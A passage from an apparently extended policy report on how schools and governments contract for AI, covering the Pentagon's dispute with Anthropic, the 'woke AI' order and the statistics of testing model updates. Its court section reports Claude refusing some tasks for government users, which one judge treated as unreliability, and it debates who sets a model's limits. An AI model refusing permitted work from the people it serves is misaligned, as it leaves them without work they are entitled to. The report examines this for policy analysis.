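By early December 2026, about two dozen districts had expressed interest in adding the standard to their contracts with Microsoft, according to Spelhaug. The United States has roughly 13,000 districts, and the interested ones may not adopt the standard. But the terms had been available for only a month, and school districts are slow to change contracts.

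Microsoft and Anthropic were the only signatories Keierleber named on 2 December. Weingarten had said in September that the union was still negotiating with OpenAI and that she wanted the terms to become an industry standard. The terms can hardly become a standard without Google, which was not a founding partner of the academy. Even if Google signed, that would not settle its dispute with schools over Search, because the standard's definition excludes search products by name.

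## The US government as a customer of AI companies

School districts, universities and unions can bargain with an AI company or stop buying from it. The federal government also has legal powers over the companies it buys from, and in 2026 it used them against Anthropic. Schools usually ask for more limits on AI, but the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was trying to remove limits on how it could use Anthropic's model, Claude. The White House had also set rules on how the models that agencies buy should handle facts and politics.

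### A version of Claude for national security

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models made for national security work, through other contractors' platforms. The most detailed public account of the arrangement is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

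For the commercial version of Claude, Anthropic trains the model to behave in certain ways, runs safeguards that can detect and sometimes block harmful use, and makes customers accept a usage policy. Claude Gov's monitoring cannot block anything and only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. The usage policy for the Pentagon was also looser, allowing offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But it had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could pick a target and launch a strike by itself.

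Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the two bans. It cannot read the Pentagon's prompts, and it cannot alter or shut down a model after delivery. To change Claude Gov, it must supply a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving. The Pentagon therefore already controlled logs and updates, as schools do not with Google or OpenAI, and this gave it much of the residual control. It did not control training or have permission for the two banned uses.

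The Pentagon did not object to the bans at first. While the bans were in force, the Pentagon's security agency gave Anthropic Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

### From a contract clause to a government-wide ban

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | The Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude on its GenAI.mil platform. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans |
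| 9 January 2026 | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause |
| 24 February | Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree |
| 26 February | Amodei refused publicly |
| 27 February | President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a "supply chain risk" and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with it |
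| 3–4 March | Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk under two separate laws |
| 9 March | Anthropic sued in California and Washington |
| 26 March | Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the measures before her |
| 8 April | The appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, declined to pause the other designation |
| 27 August | Lin ruled that the measures before her were unlawful |
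| 25 September | The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case |

Amodei argued in private emails that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Lawful surveillance could therefore still do what Anthropic feared. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

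Hegseth called these concerns "understandable" but said that the Pentagon's other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over it. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, the local radio station WFMD reported. The two sides disagreed about who would decide a hard case, though if Parnell was right, they expected to use Claude in much the same way.

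An account by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, supports its complaint about a veto. He said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders offered exceptions to the bans if officials called the company in real time. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a commander would understandably not want to phone a supplier during an operation. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in military decisions.

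The government's threats were hard to reconcile. At the February meeting, Hegseth said that he might designate Anthropic a security risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which would have meant treating the company as essential to national security and compelling it to supply Claude without the bans.

Trump's order extended beyond the military. Within days, the Treasury, the State Department, the health department, NASA and the office that manages federal employees had begun cutting off access to Claude. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and one partner switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Few companies could ignore the risk of losing other customers along with the government's business.

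The government still wanted the technology. Hegseth allowed up to six months to phase out Claude, which suggests some lock-in on the Pentagon's side too. In April, Anthropic briefed officials on its new model, Mythos, and news reports said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it.

### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws, and challenges under the newer one, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go straight to the D.C. Circuit. Lin handled the challenge under the older law, along with the challenges to Trump's and Hegseth's announcements of 27 February. Both laws let the Pentagon exclude a supplier that poses a *supply chain risk*, but they define the risk differently. The older law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The 2018 law covers the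 risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it.

Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it publicly, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. Her evidence was mostly about timing. Nobody at the Pentagon had raised a supply chain risk until the dispute was in the newspapers. The morning after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here". Michael had justified the designation partly by warning that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, but in court the government backed away from this claim and conceded that Claude was inherently no riskier than any other "black box" model.

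In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that using Claude was risky. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation abroad, so the Pentagon could not be sure that Claude would work when needed. In his view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions.

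Lin had examined incidents of this kind and thought they showed much less. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the agency was using the commercial model, and Anthropic helped solve the problem. In the military case, an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned the operation in a conversation with a software vendor. Before the Pentagon acted against Anthropic, Amodei told it that the company had no objection to that use.

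Neither incident is much evidence that Claude Gov would fail in a war. Katsas's broader point is harder to dismiss, because a new contract does not undo a model's training. Even if Anthropic had signed the "all lawful uses" clause, Claude might have refused some lawful orders. A military could reasonably prefer another vendor for that reason alone. But the 2018 law allows an exclusion only where no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Amodei had offered an orderly move to another vendor, which looks like a less intrusive measure.

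The judges' other worry also applies to every large AI model that the Pentagon could buy instead of Claude. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", and Katsas said that it might remain unpredictable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, said at the hearing that Hegseth's decision was a "spectacular" overreach, and she later dissented.

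### Where the dispute stands

For now, the two rulings leave Anthropic excluded from Pentagon work but free to sell elsewhere. Contractors cannot use Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Lin's order blocks Trump's ban for other agencies and Hegseth's attempt to stop contractors from having any dealings with Anthropic, but it leaves the Pentagon free to choose a different supplier, as the newsletter Popular AI (2026) stressed in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*.

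Contractors may be more cautious than the law requires. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised them to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A company that does a little business with the Pentagon might find that simpler than proving it never used Claude for military work.

Anthropic argues in its petition for a rehearing that the September ruling gives the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even those that have shown no sign of hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Two commentators at the legal site Lawfare give reasons to take the petition seriously. Frazier, in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading, while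 the record of Congress's debates suggests that legislators had other threats in mind. Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided whether to take it when he wrote on 20 November.

### What OpenAI and other rivals accepted

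Hegseth was largely right that other vendors would agree. Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. According to excerpts OpenAI published, it agreed to let the Pentagon use its models "for all lawful purposes". The contract bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever the law or Pentagon policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI announced another clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. According to news reports in February, Elon Musk's company xAI had also accepted the "all lawful" standard.

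OpenAI's clause on weapons is weaker than Anthropic's ban because it depends on the Pentagon's policy on human control, which the Pentagon can rewrite. OpenAI replied to this sort of criticism by saying it would run the models on its own cloud service and keep control of its safety systems, whereas Anthropic hands over a finished model and cannot see how it is used. If these arrangements work as described, OpenAI might be able to stop a forbidden use that Anthropic would never hear about.

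In an internal memo that the press later obtained, Amodei dismissed the safety measures in the OpenAI deal as "safety theater". He was writing about a competitor on the day his company lost a major customer, so his judgment carries limited weight. Outsiders can't test either company's position because the work is classified.

### Who should decide what is lawful and safe

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, made the government's case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argued that a vendor whose product is critical to military work creates uncertainty if it "reserves control over lawful military uses". Katsas made a similar point about democracy, where voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive.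 He wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Anthropic says it is not claiming the right to make military decisions. A supplier may decline to sell a product for a use it thinks the product can't safely serve, and it usually knows the product's faults better than the buyer does. That reasoning is strongest for autonomous weapons, where Anthropic objected mostly over reliability. It is weaker for surveillance, where Anthropic objected partly over what the law ought to forbid. An elected government can fairly say that its suppliers should not decide what the law forbids.

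Thayer and Anthropic both accept that a vendor may walk away, but it is harder to say what the government may do to a vendor that does. Lin wrote that the measures were an exercise of "sovereign power, not contractual power", because the government could decline to buy Claude without telling other companies to avoid Anthropic. Trade associations for government contractors told her that their members feared similar treatment without warning.

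A third concern is that Congress has voted on neither side's position. It has passed no law that settles how far the military may use AI for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Hegseth's January memo made "any lawful use" the standard term in Pentagon AI contracts, and if Anthropic had won the negotiation, a private company's usage policy would have drawn the line instead. The government's approach is more troubling when it punishes suppliers that refuse it, because a contract term that no supplier dares to refuse works much like a regulation. Unlike a regulation, it needs no public consultation, and companies that object have to go to court.

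### Rules on "woke AI"

The White House has also used purchasing to influence what models tell their users. On 23 July 2025 Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Its main example was an image generator that had changed the race or sex of historical figures such as the Founding Fathers. In the best-known case, public ridicule of such images in February 2024 led Google to pause the feature within weeks, more than a year before the order.

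The order applies to large language models that agencies buy, and it sets two principles:

- **Truth-seeking.** A model should answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** A model should be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

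The exception for judgments that users can see makes the second principle partly a rule about disclosure. The budget office's guidance of 11 December 2025 also relies on disclosure. A vendor must supply at least its acceptable use policy, a summary of how the model works and what its limits are, help for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. An agency can ask for more, such as the results of tests for political bias or information about the instructions the model receives, but it should avoid demanding the model's weights. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to bring their purchasing policies into line with the guidance.

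Neither the order nor the guidance sets a passing score or creates a central laboratory to test models, so checking compliance depends mostly on the vendor's own documents and on complaints. An agency that finds a breach must give the vendor a reasonable time to fix it. After that, it can cancel the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model. The order allows exceptions for national security systems, so the rules may barely affect products like Claude Gov.

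Supporters can reasonably say that taxpayers should not fund a chatbot that slants its answers, and that asking vendors to disclose their choices is a mild remedy. Critics point out that the order names only one ideology as an example, so officials could enforce it against one side. The order also defines neutrality loosely. An agency official might read an accurate answer about racial discrimination as either historical fact or dogma, and a cautious vendor could avoid the risk by training its model to say less. The order uses contracts to impose a standard that Congress would struggle to impose on every chatbot, because the First Amendment limits Congress's power to dictate what private companies publish.

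In the September ruling, Katsas described the principles that Anthropic trains into Claude, including respect for privacy and political freedom, before finding that its restrictions made it a risk. If the ruling stands, an agency might be able to exclude a vendor because of its model's values without giving it the time to respond that the budget office's guidance provides.

### Has the government changed a model?

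The record contains several kinds of change, and only one of them clearly involves a model's behaviour:

| Evidence | What changed | Who got the change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's looser usage policy for the Pentagon | The terms of use | The Pentagon |
| OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon | The terms of use, with OpenAI keeping its safety systems | The Pentagon |
| Refusals at the public health agency in 2025 | Claude became usable for the agency's work, but it is unclear how | The agency |
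| Claude Gov | The behaviour of a separate set of models | National security agencies |
| The rules on "woke AI" | Documents and contract terms, with no retraining publicly known | Federal agencies |

Claude Gov is the best evidence that a public customer can change a model. When Anthropic announced it in June 2025, the company said it had built the models using feedback from government customers and that they refused less often when handling classified material. This is Anthropic's own account, but the company had little reason to advertise fewer refusals unless customers wanted them. The government got this change by asking for it, months before Hegseth made any threats. His threats did not produce a new model or, as far as the court record shows, change the two bans.

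The evidence on political neutrality is weaker. In October 2025, OpenAI published a test for political bias and reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30 percent less bias than their predecessors. Anthropic published its own test in November. Both tests came out after the order and before the guidance, so the order may have encouraged the companies to publish them. But it can hardly explain the improvement in GPT-5, which OpenAI released only 15 days after Trump signed the order. Anthropic says it has trained Claude to be even-handed since early 2024, before the order.

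If a provider retrained its main model to please federal buyers, schools and universities would get the changed model too, much as Florida's objections may have altered an AP course for pupils in other states. The schools and universities would probably not find out unless the provider or an agency published the paperwork.

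## What the cases share, where they differ, and what an AI contract can use

Public customers in fifteen cases, from England's school tests to the Pentagon's use of Claude, had different amounts of control over their suppliers and found different remedies when things went wrong:

| Case | Who chose the vendor | Who could see performance | Who held the data | Who spoke for users | What leaving would have cost | The failure | The remedy that worked, if any |
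|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England's 2008 tests | QCA, by tender | ETS. QCA relied on its figures | ETS | MPs, after the failure | That year's results | Late results | Ending the contract. The 2009 results were on time |
| Texas tests | The state agency, by tender | The agency. Districts could pay for rescoring | The vendors | School districts | A new tender and testing platform | Lost answers, disputed scores | Rescoring by people |
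| Reading First | Districts, under federal pressure | Federal evaluators, years later | Not at issue | Nobody | The federal grant | Advisers with interests influenced choices | A public audit |
| Common Core tests | Member states, jointly | Member states | Not at issue | State officials | New standards and tests | Most of PARCC's members left | Votes that shortened the PARCC tests |
| College Board data in New York | Schools and the state | Only the College Board saw all its sales | The College Board | Parent campaigners | A test that nobody else sells | Colleges bought pupils' details | A state law, enforced ten years later |
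| Florida and the AP course | Schools and the state | Anyone who read the outline | Not at issue | State officials and scholars | A route to college credit | One state may have changed a national course | Scholars' public protest |
| inBloom | States | Nobody, because it closed so early | inBloom | Parent campaigners | Federal money, for New York's districts | Parents did not trust it | A state ban |
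| PowerSchool | Each district or board | PowerSchool | PowerSchool | Privacy commissioners, after the theft | Moving every pupil's records | An intruder copied millions of records | None so far |
| Los Angeles iPads | The district, by a disputed tender | Outside evaluators | Not at issue | One elected board member | Little beyond the money already spent | Unfinished lessons | Cancellation and a $6.4 million refund |
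| Los Angeles chatbot | The district, by tender | AllHere's engineers | The district, AllHere and other companies | A former AllHere engineer | Little, since few schools used it | The vendor collapsed | Switching it off |
| Google in Denmark and the Netherlands | Towns, schools and universities | Dutch testers | Google | A father and the regulators | Laptops that lessons relied on | Google used data for its own purposes | Regulators' pressure and joint bargaining |
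| Google's AI in American schools | Districts | Google and outside testers | Google | Parents' groups | A search engine, or every pupil's laptop | Google added AI without asking | In Los Angeles, hiding the AI answers |
| ChatGPT at Cal State | The chancellor's office, without a tender | Mostly OpenAI | OpenAI | A student association, after the deal | A tool with half a million accounts | The university had no say over behaviour | None so far |
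| The teachers' union standard | Each district | The company and, for some records, auditors | The company | The union | It depends on the product | Few districts have shown interest | Too early to tell |
| The Pentagon and Claude | The Pentagon | The Pentagon | The Pentagon | Nobody | Up to six months of replacement work | A dispute over limits on use | None. Two courts disagreed |

Contracts brought money back in England, Texas and Los Angeles, but changes in how a product worked mostly came from outside the contract, such as from a regulator, a state law or a public protest.

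### Four claims and their counterexamples

Penalties seem to do little unless the customer can measure performance independently, though of these three cases only QCA's fits that claim well. QCA was entitled to money for missed dates but relied on ETS's figures to tell whether a date would be missed. In Texas, everyone could see in 2016 that pupils had lost their answers, and ETS paid for it, yet online testing broke down again two years later. New York needed no independent measurement to get the College Board to stop recruiting pupils for Search during school-day tests, because anyone in the room could see whether pupils were still being asked to join.

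Measurement has worked better when it came before a decision. Dutch testers recorded what data Google's software was sending and won new terms without a fine, though a regulator's deadline helped. The federal study of Reading First was more rigorous, but its results arrived after Congress had started cutting the program's funding.

Customers who bought jointly have won more on data than those who bought alone, at least in Denmark and the Netherlands. The joint buyers also had a regulator's support, and two countries are too few to show whether that or joint purchasing mattered more. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for federal agencies, has done well on price. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* that agencies get 40 percent off Claude models when they pay by the amount of text processed,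 with no minimum purchase.

But an institution can sometimes get results alone. Cal State got a low price, Los Angeles hid Google's AI summaries, and Florida may have changed a course taught in 40 states. Joint projects also have weaknesses. PARCC shrank as states left, and inBloom would have put many states' records in one place.

Users who are left out before a contract is signed sometimes resist afterwards, as parents did with inBloom and students and faculty did at Cal State. PowerSchool's customers did not consult parents either, but hardly anyone objected until the theft. People seem to resist when they notice a product and have someone to organise them. Consultation does not always prevent resistance, as Jefferson County found with inBloom.

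Vendors often gain influence before the contract is signed, as they did when Reading First's advisers had ties to publishers and when Los Angeles officials met Apple and Pearson before the iPad tender. England is the clearest counterexample, because QCA ran a clean tender and its trouble began after signing. In the Pentagon's case, the customer rather than the vendor tried to change the terms, after using Claude for more than a year.

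Vendors have also influenced GSA's contract clause for federal purchases of AI. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others objected to a draft, as Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. The final clause includes changes that industry groups had requested, according to Robles (2026) in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*. Nvidia had argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and the final clause binds subcontractors only if they handle government data.

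This influence also comes before the contract, but outsiders can read the comments and compare them with the result, which nobody could do with the 10,000 comments on the Common Core.

### How far fifteen cases can be trusted

Fifteen cases is a small sample, and the cases are less independent than they look. Pearson or one of its companies took part in four of them, and the Los Angeles school district in three. Twelve of the fifteen involve only American customers, so they provide little evidence about countries where one ministry buys for every school.

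The larger problem is that journalists, auditors and courts looked into these cases because something had failed or was in dispute. Contracts that go well, such as one for a reading test that is delivered on time, rarely get that scrutiny, so there is little to compare the failures with. If 90 percent of failed contracts had no independent measurement, for example, its absence would look like a cause of failure, even if 90 percent of successful contracts had none either.

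The records are uneven as well. Two official investigations covered England's tests, while much of what is known about AllHere comes from a few reporters and a dismissed engineer. Secrecy probably hides some failures altogether.

A fair sample would start from a complete list, such as every school technology contract above $100,000 that several states and countries signed in a given year. Researchers would draw contracts at random, record their terms, and define failure before they knew how any of them turned out. They would follow each contract for perhaps five years, including those that customers renewed without comment. People who did not know the outcome would judge whether the customer had measured performance independently.

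If 35 percent of contracts without independent measurement failed, against 20 percent of contracts with it, researchers would need only about 135 of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. But measurement might not be the cause, since careful customers might both measure more and choose better vendors. A state could avoid this problem by offering free testing to districts chosen by lottery.

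GSA's clause will not provide such a comparison by itself. Officials can add it to existing contracts at their discretion (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*), and they may well start with the vendors that worry them most.

### Which lessons weaken with AI

A provider can update a model for every customer at once, so a test covers only the version then running. This weakens the lesson that England and Los Angeles seem to teach most plainly, which is to test the whole product before relying on it. But it strengthens the case for testing together, because one customer's test of a new model is useful to all the others.

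AI models also vary in their output, so the same question can get a good answer one day and a bad one the next. A fixed payment for each failure makes sense for a lost exam answer, but less sense for an AI tutor that gives away homework answers in 2 percent of conversations, a rate that may be as low as any product on sale achieves. The contract has to set an acceptable failure rate and a way to measure it.

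Vendors' comparisons need the same caution. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) re-examined a public ranking of nine language models and found that three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were too small to distinguish from chance.

Texas should have itemised what it was buying when it contracted for its tests, but a customer can hardly do that with general-purpose AI products, so the contract's definitions matter a great deal. The teachers' union standard leaves out general office software. GSA's June draft also exempted AI in common products such as word processors, but Will reported that the final clause expressly covers document and productivity tools.

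Few companies make frontier models, which weakens a public institution's threat to leave a vendor. Texas had little choice among testing companies and ended up rehiring Pearson. A district that drops one AI tutor may find that the next one runs on the same model. The district may still be able to run a less capable model on its own machines, or do without. AI hardly changes the lessons about deleting data, declaring interests and passing on bad news.

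### Seven contract terms

| Term | What the contract would provide | The case behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice and retesting | The vendor gives 30 days' notice of a new model and access to it alongside the old one. The district can keep the old one until the test is over | Cal State, which had no right to a warning about most updates |
| Access to logs | The district can read and export conversations. The vendor keeps records of who opened them for at least a year | PowerSchool, which missed earlier logins partly because it kept logs too briefly |
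| Deletion dates | The vendor deletes conversations after each school year and everything else within 30 days of the contract's end, then confirms it in writing | PowerSchool, where one Canadian board's records went back to 1965 |
| Disclosure of interests | The vendor names everyone who earns money if the deal goes through, and lists its payments and gifts to district staff and advisers | AllHere, whose consultant claimed a commission of about $630,000 |
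| A named responsible official | One official receives every warning, can switch the product off and reports to the elected board each term | England, where QCA's chief executive did not see the regulator's warning |
| A tested way out | Once a year, one school works without the product for a week, and staff load its exported data into another system | Helsingør, whose schools had no replacement when the regulator banned their laptops |
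| Control of behavioural limits | Neither side can loosen a limit alone. Either can tighten one if it gives written reasons, and the other can ask for a review | The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and Florida's mostly unwritten objections |

The federal clause already covers much of the first three terms. GSA published a draft in March 2026, rewrote it in June and put the final version into effect on 19 October. Before replacing a model, a contractor must make reasonable efforts to give the customer access to both versions for at least 30 days, or 15 for a minor update (Zava, *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, 2026). The government can also run its own automated tests on the same system its staff use. The clause overrides any conflicting terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

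The final clause is weak on updates in two ways. It requires only "reasonable efforts", and it gives the contractor seven days to report a change that weakens safeguards, counted from when the contractor identifies the problem, which may be well after the change has reached users. The June draft was stronger on timing because it required 30 days' notice of planned material changes, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026).

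Resellers also pose a difficulty, because they do not control when the provider retires a model. Zava notes that a contractor reselling a model only has to pass on the provider's notice within five business days and do its best to arrange access to the successor. Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice that it would retire one version of Claude on 30 November 2026. OpenAI had scheduled its testing service to shut down on the same day, so a customer using both would have had to replace its model and its testing tools at the same time.

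A customer should therefore keep its own test questions and keep them secret, because a vendor that knows the questions can tune its product to them. The March draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) treated the government's tests as government data and put the government under no obligation to share them.

Keeping logs long enough to investigate a breach conflicts with deleting data early. PowerSchool learned of its theft 102 days after the last of the earlier logins, so access records kept for only 90 days would have missed them all. A contract can resolve this by setting different retention periods for access records and conversations. A list of who opened a file and when reveals little about a pupil and can be kept for years, while the conversations themselves can be deleted much sooner. Zava reports that the final GSA clause also requires the contractor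 to delete indexes, backups and versions of a model that it adjusted using government data, which a promise to delete "files" could miss.

Limits on an AI system's behaviour are the hardest term to write. GSA's March draft clause would have given the government a licence for "any lawful Government purpose". It would also have barred a system from refusing requests because of the contractor's own policies, though it did not require anyone to retrain a model. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* linked the draft to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. By June, GSA had narrowed the licence to the work described in each contract, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

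The rule that either side can tighten a limit alone can cause problems in schools. A filter that stops a tutor from discussing suicide might look like a tightening, but it could also stop the tutor from helping a pupil who mentions it, and it might block *Romeo and Juliet*. The other side therefore needs a right to ask for a review, and the reasons have to be in writing.

Governments outside the United States have published templates too. Australia issued model clauses for buying AI on 17 March 2025, according to the Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal update no. 327* (2025). The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) is a working document, not an official position. Sanchez-Graells objects in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* that the EU clauses' article on accuracy and robustness leaves the substance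 to two annexes, one blank and the other nearly so. The gap is understandable, since an acceptable error rate depends on the product, but it leaves a small customer to draft the hardest terms alone.

Few vendors will accept all seven terms from one district. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* warns that unrealistic demands can prolong negotiations or sink them, and that even a stringent contract is not a failsafe. On its own, a district can appoint the official, make its staff declare their interests and rehearse a week without the product. Notice, logs and deletion need the vendor's signature, so a district with little bargaining power would do best to ask for those as part of a group.

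### One district tests an update

Suppose a district with 4,000 pupils buys an AI tutor and instructs it never to give the full answer to homework. The pupils each have three conversations with it a week, 12,000 in total.

Before launch, the district runs 3,000 test conversations and finds no abusive replies. If the true rate of abusive replies is *p*, the chance of 3,000 clean conversations is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.1 percent, so the district can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below that. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, give surgeons a shortcut for estimating this limit, which is to divide 3 by the number of trials.

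Even if the test finds no abusive replies, it cannot rule out a rate just below 0.1 percent, which would mean almost 12 abusive replies a week in this district. The estimate also assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones. If staff test only polite questions about fractions, they will not learn how the tutor responds to an angry teenager, which is another reason to ask for logs.

In October the provider updates the model. The old version gave away homework answers in 2 percent of conversations, and the district wants to know if the new one does so in 3 percent. That would mean 360 lapses a week instead of 240. The usual formula for the number of conversations per version is

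*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.02 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.97] ÷ (0.03 − 0.02)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent in a two-sided test, which looks for a change in either direction. The 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real rise of this size. The square brackets contain the random variation in each version's results, and the last term is the square of the difference the district wants to detect. The calculation is 7.84 × 0.0487 ÷ 0.0001, or about 3,800 conversations for each version.

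Generating 7,600 conversations is cheap, about $150 at an assumed 2 cents each. Marking them is not. If a member of staff costs $40 an hour and needs three minutes per conversation, the bill depends heavily on how small a rise the district wants to catch:

| Rise to detect | Conversations per version | Hours to mark both versions | Cost of marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2 to 3 percent | About 3,800 | 380 | $15,200 |
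| From 2 to 4 percent | About 1,100 | 110 | $4,400 |
| From 2 to 5 percent | About 580 | 58 | $2,300 |

The test in the first row would take one person more than nine weeks. The federal clause allows 30 days for a major update and 15 for a minor one, so the district would need more than two people working full time to finish in the first case and more than four in the second. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends sizing a test to the smallest change that would alter the decision. If the district would keep the tutor at 3 percent and drop it at 5, the test in the last row is large enough.

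Asking both versions the same questions also helps, because they will fail some of the same ones. If half of the old version's failures recur in the new one, about 2,300 questions are enough, instead of 3,800. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for such paired tests and an adjustment for questions that come in related groups. The adjustment matters because the district learns less from 38 variations on each of 100 questions than from 3,800 separate questions.

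An *AI judge*, a second model that marks the first one's answers, would save most of the labour but makes its own mistakes. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) treats about 5 percent as the typical share of verdicts a judge changes when it marks the same items again. That is larger than either rate the district is trying to compare.

A judge that wrongly failed 2.5 percent of good answers would produce roughly that much inconsistency. If it also missed one in ten real failures, true failure rates of 2 and 3 percent would show up as about 4.3 and 5.1 percent, and the district would need more than 9,000 conversations per version to tell them apart.

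The district would do better to have the judge flag suspicious conversations and have people read only those. On the same assumptions, it would need about 4,250 conversations per version, but its staff would read only about 400 in total, which would take 20 hours and cost $800. Staff would also have to occasionally add known failures to the conversations the judge screens, to check how many it misses.

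Frequent updates also make false alarms more likely. If the provider changes the model every month and the district tests each change at a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 percent. The district should therefore repeat a test before it acts on a bad result. AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, are even harder to test. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that detecting a two-point improvement with 80 percent power takes nine complete runs of a test for each agent.

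Few small districts have anyone who could do this. Educators and experts say in *Schools spend big on AI, but struggle to know what's worth buying* (Sequeira, 2026) that districts carry much of the burden of vetting AI products on their own. The Federation of American Scientists recommends that states set up technical assistance programmes for them. If a state ran the full $15,200 test once for 300 districts, the cost would be about $51 per district. The state's test would not cover each district's own instructions to the tutor, so a district that changed them would still need its own smaller test, perhaps the $2,300 version.
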